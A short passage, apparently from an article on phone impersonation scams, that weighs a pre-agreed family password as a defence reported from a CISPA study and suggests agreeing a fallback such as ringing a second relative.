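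A password agreed in advance, the defence that participants in the CISPA study favoured, covers the cases where calling back fails. It can't be something strangers could find online, such as the dog's name. The family also has to remember it in a panic, perhaps years later, and a caller who sobs that they've forgotten it will sound quite convincing. If the family has already agreed what to do in that case, such as ringing a second relative before sending anything, they have less to decide during the call.
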